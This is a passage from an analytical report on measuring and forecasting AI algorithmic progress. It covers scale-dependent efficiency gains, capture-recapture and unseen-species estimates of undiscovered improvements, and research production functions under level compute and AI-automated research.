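| Total | 3,360x | 11.7 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in doublings. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360x and 22,000x could come from data, tokens, many small inventions, or errors in the extrapolation.

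The gain from Chinchilla's rule shows that a trend from small models can be badly misleading. Kaplan's faulty rule happens to be nearly right at some scales, so correcting it there gains little. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain of 1.5x at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.0x at 10¹⁹, 3.4x at 10²² and 7.3x at 10²³. A researcher who extended the trend between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ would have expected the correction to be useless in large models. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which isn't known for many models.

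### Gains that do not multiply

If the separate gains in the small Transformer, including the switch from LSTMs, were independent, they would multiply to 21.7x. The measured combined gain was 7.9x, or about two-thirds as many doublings. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the same multiplication predicts 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x.

A likely reason is that the parts of a modern Transformer work best together, so removing one hurts performance more than adding it to the older design would have helped. Adding up the losses from removing each part therefore overstates their combined contribution. How much to discount for this is uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the changes after 2017 gave 2.7x, much closer to the prediction, while the total fell to 5.9x.

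Results in Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, show a similar shortfall. They tested combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at five budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data gave a 12.0x compute gain and newer recipes 3.7x, which would multiply to 44x, but together they gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, and a forecast needs the gain measured with both together.

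### How far to trust the extrapolation

The loss curves come from tiny models, Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total gain is to the difference between the two exponents. When they changed that difference by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, compared with their original estimate of 3,360x.

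Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating this far, since the effect of scale could change in larger models. Another concern is that the study's team tuned only the learning rate, using 5% of the usual training data per trial. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find LSTMs that scale better.

They also treat the changes after 2017 as equally useful at every scale, because the older Transformer's exponent of 0.089 is close to the modern one's 0.093. But if those exponents are accurate, even this small difference would nearly double the gain from those changes between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. The constant 2x for mixture of experts may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰, and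 in both the gain grows with compute. It also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps at small scale but becomes harmful with enough compute.

It seems safe to believe that much of the historical gain depended on scale. The 88% figure is much less certain, and it describes a particular list of inventions up to 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on RL.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

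In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mostly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimate gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. They estimate gains of about 1.7x each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which are compute-independent. They conclude that progress could continue if compute stopped growing, but without many of the largest gains.

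The experiments testing this distinction used models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. In the table, a gain below 1x means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Their category | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token draws on fewer earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (a design for faster inference) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
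| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both of these, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The compute-dependent changes improved with size, as expected. But the bundle of supposedly compute-independent changes lost more than half its doublings when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, the bundle would help little in a large model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and some of the figures look wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be at least 1x by Sanderson and colleagues' definition.

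### Why yearly estimates disagree

Recent estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from less than 2x to 60x. Most of the difference comes from what they measure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, S, and assumed that

S = k × ln C + b,

where k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, and then tracked b in the most capable models of each period. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6x. The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate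 rose to 9x. Ho and colleagues assumed the same gain at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, measured catch-up instead. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or by about 60 with subjective weights. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, and MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

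| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8x | Pretraining compute for equal performance, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | The same period, reconstructed from individual inventions |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | Compute for the same test score, at no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | Compute for the same capability score, without distilled models |
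| MIRI | 16x or 60x | The least compute of any model with a given score, including distilled ones |

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains part of the gap. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a 2018 language model, with 3% of the training compute. This counts as a gain of about 33x in training efficiency in a catch-up estimate, although DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. During a pause in frontier training, models trained with less compute could keep catching up for a while, but there would be no new, stronger models to distill.

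Some of the catch-up also comes from moving compute from training to inference. The full version of MIRI's post compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed about a tenth of the training compute of the older Qwen2.5-72B and beat it 7.5 months later, but it writes much longer answers and costs more to run. Newer models may also score higher because developers train them for the benchmarks. In the comments on the post, a critic raised both problems but agreed that 3x a year was too low an estimate for catch-up.

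Measured progress can be rapid or zero depending on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. The model's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that of several well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year, some measure training efficiency and others inference efficiency. Epoch AI's own best guess, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to better algorithms alone. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the gain.

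### What happens when compute stays level

If training runs stopped growing, the 63% annual efficiency gain measured against LSTMs would stop too, even if research went on as before. Forethought compares growing and constant compute using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x with growing compute, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155x at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower pace comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

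A forecast that assumes constant compute should leave out this growth. But laboratories would keep the gains they already have, and they could still experiment at large scale. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP. An experiment with 1% of that would use 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 80 times the compute at which Gundlach's extrapolation ends. Researchers could therefore still discover a method that only starts to help at 10²³ FLOP, but not one that needs 10²⁸.

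Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a member of Sanderson's team, argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That was true by the standards of their time. The larger version of the original Transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a figure Sanderson and colleagues take from the 2017 paper that introduced it. A laboratory could now repeat that run more than 40,000 times with 10²⁴ FLOP. If compute stopped growing, it would limit the number of large experiments much more than it would limit tests of ideas at the original Transformer's scale.

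More improvements could remain at today's scale than the past suggests. Forethought describes each increase in compute as opening a new pool of methods that matter only at that scale and above. Researchers have had the least time to explore the newest pool, so much of it may remain unexplored when compute stops growing. Nobody has measured the size of these pools, and Forethought acknowledges that accounting for scale could raise or lower a forecast.

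A legal limit that forced training runs to shrink, however, would prevent researchers from using methods that depend on larger scale or testing them at full size. One proposal that Forethought discusses would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a cap would also stay effective for longer if progress at constant compute is slower than the usual 3x a year. Researchers would close the 100x gap in 4.2 years at 3x a year, but would need 10.2 years at Patel and Han's 1.57x, though that rate comes from small models and leaves out post-training.

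### Correcting an estimate

To correct the gain from a new method, researchers should compare it with the old one at several sizes and tune both at each size. Suppose the gain is 1.20x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.32x at 10²⁰ and 1.45x at 10²¹. It grows by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, so

f(C) ≈ 1.20 × (C / 10¹⁹)^0.041.

The trend predicts 1.76x at 10²³ FLOP. If the smallest and largest measurements could each be wrong by 5%, the prediction ranges from about 1.5x to 2.0x.

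The next step is to test the method together with the rest of the recipe. If the combined gain has only two-thirds of the predicted doublings, as in Gundlach's small Transformer, a simple correction is to multiply the doublings from each method by two-thirds. The 1.76x gain then becomes 1.76^0.67 ≈ 1.46x. Ideally, researchers would repeat the joint test at several sizes, because the overlap between methods may also change with scale.

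Any report of the estimate should state that nobody tested the method above 10²¹ FLOP. The range of 1.5x to 2.0x covers measurement error but not a change in the trend, and such changes do happen. In Patel and Han's experiments, the Pile, a large and varied dataset, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, but they expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText at larger scale because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. One run of each method at 10²² FLOP would take as much compute as a thousand pairs of runs at 10¹⁹, but it could reveal a change in the trend that small runs would miss, however many were done.

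## Estimating undiscovered improvements from those already found

Correcting a measured gain for scale doesn't account for improvements that nobody has found. Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals, and they use the pattern of catches to estimate how many they missed. Software testers estimate undetected faults in a similar way, and oil companies forecast future finds from past ones. No published work seems to apply these methods to AI research yet, so the AI examples have to use invented numbers.

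### Overlap between two searches

An ecologist catches n₁ animals, marks them and lets them go, then later catches n₂, of which m carry marks. The estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Capture-recapture can estimate how many improvements remain undiscovered by treating two research teams' findings as the two catches. Suppose one team finds 20 improvements to a training recipe, another finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all possible improvements, the total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 improvements, which leaves 21 undiscovered.

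The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. If 50 improvements exist and the teams search independently, the overlap will usually fall between 4 and 8 by chance, which gives estimates from 75 down to 38.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) gives the assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates: the searches are independent, the population stays the same, and every item is equally easy to find. Research violates all three. The table shows how dependence between searches changes the estimate when the true total is 50.

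| Teams | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated undiscovered | Actually undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 50 | 21 | 21 |
| Read the same papers | 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Have different specialities | 2 | 150 | 117 | 17 |

Unequal difficulty can make the estimate even less accurate. Suppose 100 improvements exist, 20 of them easy and 80 hard, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each easy one and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 18, and 10 of those are found by both, so together they find 26. The formula gives a total of about 32, which suggests that only about 6 remain undiscovered, when the true number is 74.

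AI agents probably suffer from both problems. Nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's August experiment found similar ideas, so an estimate of what remained, based on their overlap, would be low even if they had all missed the same improvements.

The population of improvements also changes while researchers work, because adding one component to a recipe can make another useless. Someone has to decide whether two finds are the same improvement, and the estimate is sensitive to that decision. If a stricter judge counts 2 of the 6 shared improvements as different, the estimate rises from 50 to 75.

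Statisticians have tried to relax the independence assumption, as in Chun's *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006). But measuring how strongly the searches are correlated requires either outside information or more than two teams. Two lists give only three numbers (14 improvements found only by the first team, 9 only by the second and 6 by both), and the formula already uses all three to estimate the total and each team's success rate.

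### Trials on software with known defects

According to Briand and colleagues, the software engineer Harlan Mills suggested a method in 1972 that doesn't need a second team, which is to plant artificial faults in a program before testing and see what share the tester finds. A laboratory could do the same by removing 10 known improvements from a recipe. If agents put back 4 of the 10 and also find 6 new ones, the estimate is 6 / 0.4 = 15 new improvements in total, with 9 still to find.

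Critics of Mills' method objected that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. The problem would probably be worse in AI, because the agents may have read about the missing components during training. If the agents find only 10% of the unknown improvements, the same 6 discoveries would imply a total of 60.

Later testers stopped planting faults and instead compared what several independent inspectors found. Briand and colleagues tested this method on records from professionals at a NASA centre, who had read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the inspectors into teams of different sizes and applied six estimators to each team's results.

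The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, none of the six methods was accurate enough for practical use. The most suitable method for three inspectors was typically 27% too low, while others occasionally gave large overestimates, in one case about 15 times the true number. Accuracy improved with four or more inspectors, especially for methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. The two-team calculation above therefore helps explain the idea but is too unreliable to use for forecasts.

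### Improvements found only once

With many searches, researchers can estimate how many items remain undiscovered from the number of times each known item turned up. Statisticians call this the unseen species problem. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces it through studies of Alpine plants and butterflies, wartime code breaking and the size of Shakespeare's vocabulary.

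Suppose many teams work independently and report 100 successes, covering 60 different improvements. Forty of these improvements appear once, 10 appear twice and 10 appear four times. The rare ones provide nearly all the information about what remains undiscovered, since any large search would find the common ones.

Let f₁ be the number of items found once, f₂ the number found twice, and n the total number of reports. I. J. Good, who developed the approach with Alan Turing, showed that the chance that the next report is of a new item is about f₁ / n, here 40%. As *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* explains, statisticians used this to estimate the total by dividing the number of items found by 1 − f₁ / n. That gives 60 / 0.6 = 100 improvements, of which 40 are undiscovered. This estimate of the total is reliable only if all improvements are about equally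 easy to find.

Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of missing items as

f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 40² / (2 × 10) = 80.

This estimate is twice the other one from the same data, and *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* describes it as only a lower bound. *Saved in translation*, a historical study of lost medieval literature, uses it the same way, on the view that a reliable minimum is more useful than an inaccurate best guess.

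Mistakes in the data strongly affect the estimate because most of them look like rare finds. In biology, errors in reading DNA create species that don't exist, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* offers a correction. In AI research, a lucky training run can create a false improvement in the same way. If 10 of the 40 improvements reported once are flukes, Chao's estimate falls from 80 to 30² / 20 = 45. Retesting all 40 would take little work compared with the search.

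A planner may care less about the total than about what the next year of work will bring. Good and George Toulmin answered this in 1956, as *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts. If the next sample is t times as large as the first, the expected number of new items is

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − t⁴ × f₄ + …

For another 100 reports, t = 1 and the formula gives 40 − 10 − 10 = 20 new improvements. For another 200, t = 2 and it gives 80 − 40 − 160 = −120, which is impossible. This happens because the powers of t magnify small chance variations in the data.

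Smoother versions of the formula can forecast further ahead. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) reports that they stay reliable up to a multiple of the original sample that grows with the logarithm of the sample's size, and that no method can do better in general. Lengthening a record from 100 items to 10,000 therefore only roughly doubles that multiple. To go further, a forecaster has to assume something about the unseen items. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that the frequencies of rare items follow a power law and provides prediction intervals under that assumption.

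### Multiple discoveries

The closest thing to a repeated catch in science is a discovery that several people make independently, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a "multiple". Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science contains thousands of multiples, and cited a list of about 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. In 1961 he had gone further and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), which would make a discovery made only once the exception that needs explaining.

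Later researchers, including the psychologist Dean Simonton in 1978, compared such lists with a Poisson distribution. This describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of making it happen. If each possible discovery has μ discoverers on average, the share with exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, about 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more.

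Chao's estimator follows from this model. If there are N possible discoveries, then f₁ = N × μ × e^(−μ) and f₂ = N × μ² × e^(−μ) / 2. It follows that f₁² / (2 × f₂) = N × e^(−μ), which is the number of discoveries nobody has made. When some discoveries are easier than others, μ varies between them and the same calculation gives too low a number, so Chao's figure is a minimum.

Real discoveries seem to vary a lot in this way. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference in later citations. The number of papers per discovery had a long tail, which doesn't fit a Poisson model with a single μ. But displacing the same reference is a loose test of whether two papers made the same discovery.

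A more basic problem in AI research is that publication prevents repeat discoveries, because once an improvement is online, other researchers cite it instead of discovering it again. Huang looked for simultaneous discoveries among ICLR submissions, starting with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that seemed to have had a similar influence on later work. After he required different authors, at least three citations each and an identifiable topic, 162 pairs remained, and only 4 of them were about the same topic. He counts one of those 4 as confirmed, but it pairs a paper on whether objects fit through spaces with a safety benchmark for robot hands, which seem unlikely to be the same discovery. Huang suggests that preprints replace parallel discoveries with chains of citations.

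An unseen-species estimator would give an absurd answer on such data. If 100 reports contain 98 improvements found once and one found twice, Chao's formula estimates that 98² / 2 = 4,802 are still to be found. That figure reflects how quickly people read each other's papers. Shared reading before a search makes the estimate too low, quick publication afterwards makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

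### Discovery curves from oil exploration

Oil geologists plot the total amount of oil found against effort, usually the number of exploratory wells. The curve tends to rise steeply and then flatten, because large fields are easier to hit. J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts gave a simple model in *Economics of Drilling for Cretaceous Oil on East Flank of Denver-Julesburg Basin* (1958). For fields of area A in a basin of area B, the share found after w wells is

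1 − e^(−c × A × w / B),

where c is 1 for random drilling and higher if geologists choose the sites well. After 100 random wells, a field that covers 1% of the basin has a 63% chance of discovery. A field a hundredth of that size has a 1% chance.

The same kind of curve could describe research. Suppose the first 1,000 hours of work on a training task yield 4 doublings of speed, the next 1,000 yield 2 and the next 1,000 yield 1. If the yield keeps halving, all future work will add 1 more doubling. If the yield instead falls by a quarter each time, from 4 to 3 to 2.25, future work will add 6.75 doublings. The forecast depends almost entirely on how fast the yield falls, so a few noisy data points are a weak basis for it.

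There is some reason to expect researchers to find large gains first in AI too, since they try the most promising ideas early and a large gain stands out from the noise of a small experiment. But an oil field's size directly affects the chance of hitting it, and no such law applies to ideas. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a gain that is very large at scale could go unnoticed while experiments stayed small.

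New technology can also start a second curve. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a related method, fitting a curve to production over time, to forecast that US oil output would peak by about 1970. It did, and then declined for most of the next four decades. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing then made it profitable to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed the old peak. Geologists had long known that the shale contained oil, but estimates based on older techniques left most of it out. A forecast for AI would fail in the same way if better agents or software made a large group of existing ideas easy to test. A discovery curve drawn from the speedrun records in June 2025 would have flattened near 3 minutes, about twice the record nine months later.

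### Counts and values

The capture-recapture example ended with 21 undiscovered improvements. If each makes training 0.5% faster and they all combine, the total gain is 1.005^21 ≈ 1.11, or about 11%. One architecture change that made training 1.2x faster would exceed all of them together, and matching a 2x gain would take 139 improvements of 0.5%.

Now suppose each of the 21 has a 1% chance of being a 10x gain. There is an 81% chance that none of them is, but the possibility still adds about 0.7 doublings to the expected total, while the 21 ordinary gains add only 0.15. Most of the expected value then comes from something that probably won't happen, and you can't tell this from the count of 21 alone.

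Researchers could sort the improvements found so far by size and estimate how many remain in each group. This may also help when some improvements are harder to find than others, since Briand and colleagues cite earlier work in which sorting defects into classes of similar difficulty improved some estimates. The method works best for small gains, because a field that has made two very large discoveries has almost no data on how many more there are.

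### Records that would support an estimate

Merton pointed out that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Published AI research has the same gap. Huang found that 71% of papers rejected by ICLR never reappeared on a preprint server or in another indexed venue, and most failed experiments never become papers.

A laboratory could collect better data by giving at least four groups the same recipe, chips and budget, and keeping them apart until the end. Each group would record every idea it tried, the hours and compute it used, and the result. Someone who didn't know which group had found what would then match the improvements across groups and retest them. Improvements found by more than one group would provide the overlap, and the recorded effort would be the horizontal axis of a discovery curve.

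The failed trials would show whether a group missed an improvement because it never had the idea or because it tested the idea badly. Suppose all four groups try the same new optimizer and only one tunes it well enough to see a gain. In a list of successes, the optimizer would look like a rare find that three groups had overlooked, although the idea was obvious and only the tuning was difficult. A larger tuning budget for the existing groups would then help much more than adding groups with new ideas.

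## Projecting the pace of discovery when inputs stop growing

A planner who knows how much remains undiscovered still doesn't know how long researchers will take to find it. Economists project the pace with a research production function, an equation that relates the rate of progress to research inputs and to the progress already made. For AI, with experimental compute as the only input, it is

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ.

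Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same performance takes half the training compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is experimental compute and k is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes the return to running more experiments.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples, unless experimental compute rises enough to compensate. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling experimental compute doubles the growth rate. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

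The equation comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider it appropriate where exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponentially growing efficiency. That describes AI over the past decade reasonably well. Applying the equation to a slowdown is more speculative, since nobody has yet observed AI research with level inputs for years.

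### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and find that productivity has fallen sharply in every field they examined. Doubling computer chip density on the schedule known as Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

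That figure gives a rough value for β. Chip density doubled about every two years, which makes about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. For growth to stay constant, research effort had to rise in proportion to A^β (taking λ as 1), so 18 = (2^21)^β and β ≈ 0.2. Each doubling of density needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. For the US economy, β is about 2.5 by one estimate, so each doubling of productivity needs 5.7 times as much research as the last.

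Other measures also show a decline. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes a figure from Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the US economy halves every 13 years. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports from the same research that companies would need 15 times as many researchers as 30 years ago to grow at the same rate.

Research productivity could fall within every existing line of research without falling across the economy, if new lines keep opening. An earlier draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* takes this objection seriously. It matters less here because the estimate covers only existing methods, and opening a new line would take a fundamentally new idea. But evidence from chips, crops and medicines is only a loose guide to AI. The studies also count researchers and leave out computing power, so they support a positive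 β but don't give its value for AI.

### What level compute would mean

When experimental compute is level, the equation has an exact solution. Multiplying both sides by β × A^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β:

d(A^β)/dt = β × k × E^λ.

Everything on the right is now constant, so A^β rises in a straight line. If g is the growth rate of A at the start of the slowdown, then

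A(t) / A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β).

The table shows the total efficiency gain after five years, taking g = 1.1 a year, which corresponds to tripling each year (e^1.1 ≈ 3). The last two columns assume λ = 0.5. The values of β and λ are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to AI data. On the old trend, with experimental compute still growing, the five-year gain would be about 240x.

| β | Experimental compute stays level | Halved at the start | Cut to a tenth |
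|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32x | 15x | 4.2x |
| 0.75 | 8.8x | 6.2x | 3.0x |
| 1.5 | 4.4x | 3.6x | 2.4x |

The slowdown would be easy to miss at first. With β = 0.75, efficiency would rise 2.2x in the first year instead of 3x, a difference well within the disagreement between published estimates of algorithmic progress. By the end of the fifth year, the pace would have dropped to 1.24x a year.

With λ = 0.5, halving experimental compute, E, makes every gain take √2 ≈ 1.4 times as long, so researchers reach the five-year result after about seven years. At β = 0.75, a laboratory that doubled its experimental compute by moving chips from final training runs would reach 13x in five years instead of 8.8x.

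The solution also changes estimates of how long a limit on training compute would last. The 100x gap in the earlier examples closes in 4.2 years if methods keep improving 3x a year. If experimental compute also stopped growing, closing it would take about 8 years with β = 0.25, 37 years with β = 0.75 and 600 years with β = 1.5. A government that limits only the size of training runs, and lets experimental compute grow, gives up most of that extra time.

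The equation has no upper limit on A, so the projection needs a separate estimate of how much improvement remains in existing methods. If they contained only a 20x improvement, it would run out in about four years at β = 0.25, and reaching the 32x in the table would require new ideas.

### Forecasting task length from compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same equation to project METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

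Their argument starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is then

γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency),

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, efficiency settles at a growth rate λ/β times as high, because only then does the growing number of experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a laboratory's compute, both terms are proportional to the growth of its total compute. Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

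This works only if γ stays constant as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues tested that on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, mostly inferring the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

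One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay agents that complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress must come after compute growth has slowed.

The forecast leaves out the transition to slower growth. Taken literally, the proportional rule implies that algorithmic progress stops as soon as compute stops growing, whereas the exact solution gives a further 8.8x in five years with β = 0.75. With their estimate of γ (about 0.45), that would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of 8.8^0.45 ≈ 2.7. This is small next to the 380x that the old trend would bring, but it is the entire gain that research would produce over those five years with level inputs.

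Whitfill and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that growth converges to its new rate within months when compute is growing quickly, and only slightly more slowly in a slowdown. Near the new rate, the remaining difference halves every ln 2 / (λ × growth of E) years. With λ = 0.75, that is 10 months if experimental compute triples every year but 3.5 years if it grows by only 30%. The shortcut is therefore least accurate in severe slowdowns, where it overstates the delay. Another simplification understates the delay. If the flattening for the largest models is real, one-week tasks slip by seven years in their model instead of two.

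They also assume that labour never limits progress, and check this by adding researchers to the equation. If compute growth halves while the number of researchers keeps rising, the growth of the time horizon falls by 45% instead of 50%.

In one run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, slower growth also delays the arrival of an automated coder (an AI that could take over all of a developer's programming work) from 2030 to 2039. This nine-year delay is not directly comparable with the four-year delay for one-month tasks, because the models and milestones differ.

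### When AI does the research

Research labour can keep growing even if compute does not. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them, and the added systems find further gains. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what happens once AI can do every research task while the supply of chips stays fixed.

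In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must break down at some point.

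The research production function gives the same result. When AI labour replaces E as the input, and the amount of labour is proportional to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β+λ).

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. Even with r below 1, progress can be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year.

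Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which gives 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. But the image-recognition analysis measured research input by the number of researchers, while their computing power was also growing. If some of the progress came from the extra compute, crediting all of it to researchers makes the estimate of r too high for a period when compute is flat.

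### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. How much this would hold them back depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the question with a standard formula from economics,

pace of research = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

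where K is compute, L is labour, and both equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. As L grows without limit and K stays at 1, the pace approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

| ρ | Maximum pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Even if research ran at six times its normal speed, ideas would still get harder to find. If it ran at that speed from the first day of a slowdown, with constant compute and β = 0.75, the five-year gain would be (1 + 0.75 × 6 × 5.5)^(1/0.75) ≈ 76x. That is far more than the 8.8x at normal speed, but less than the 240x on the old trend with growing compute. On these assumptions, unlimited labour would make up for much of the missing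 compute, but not all of it.

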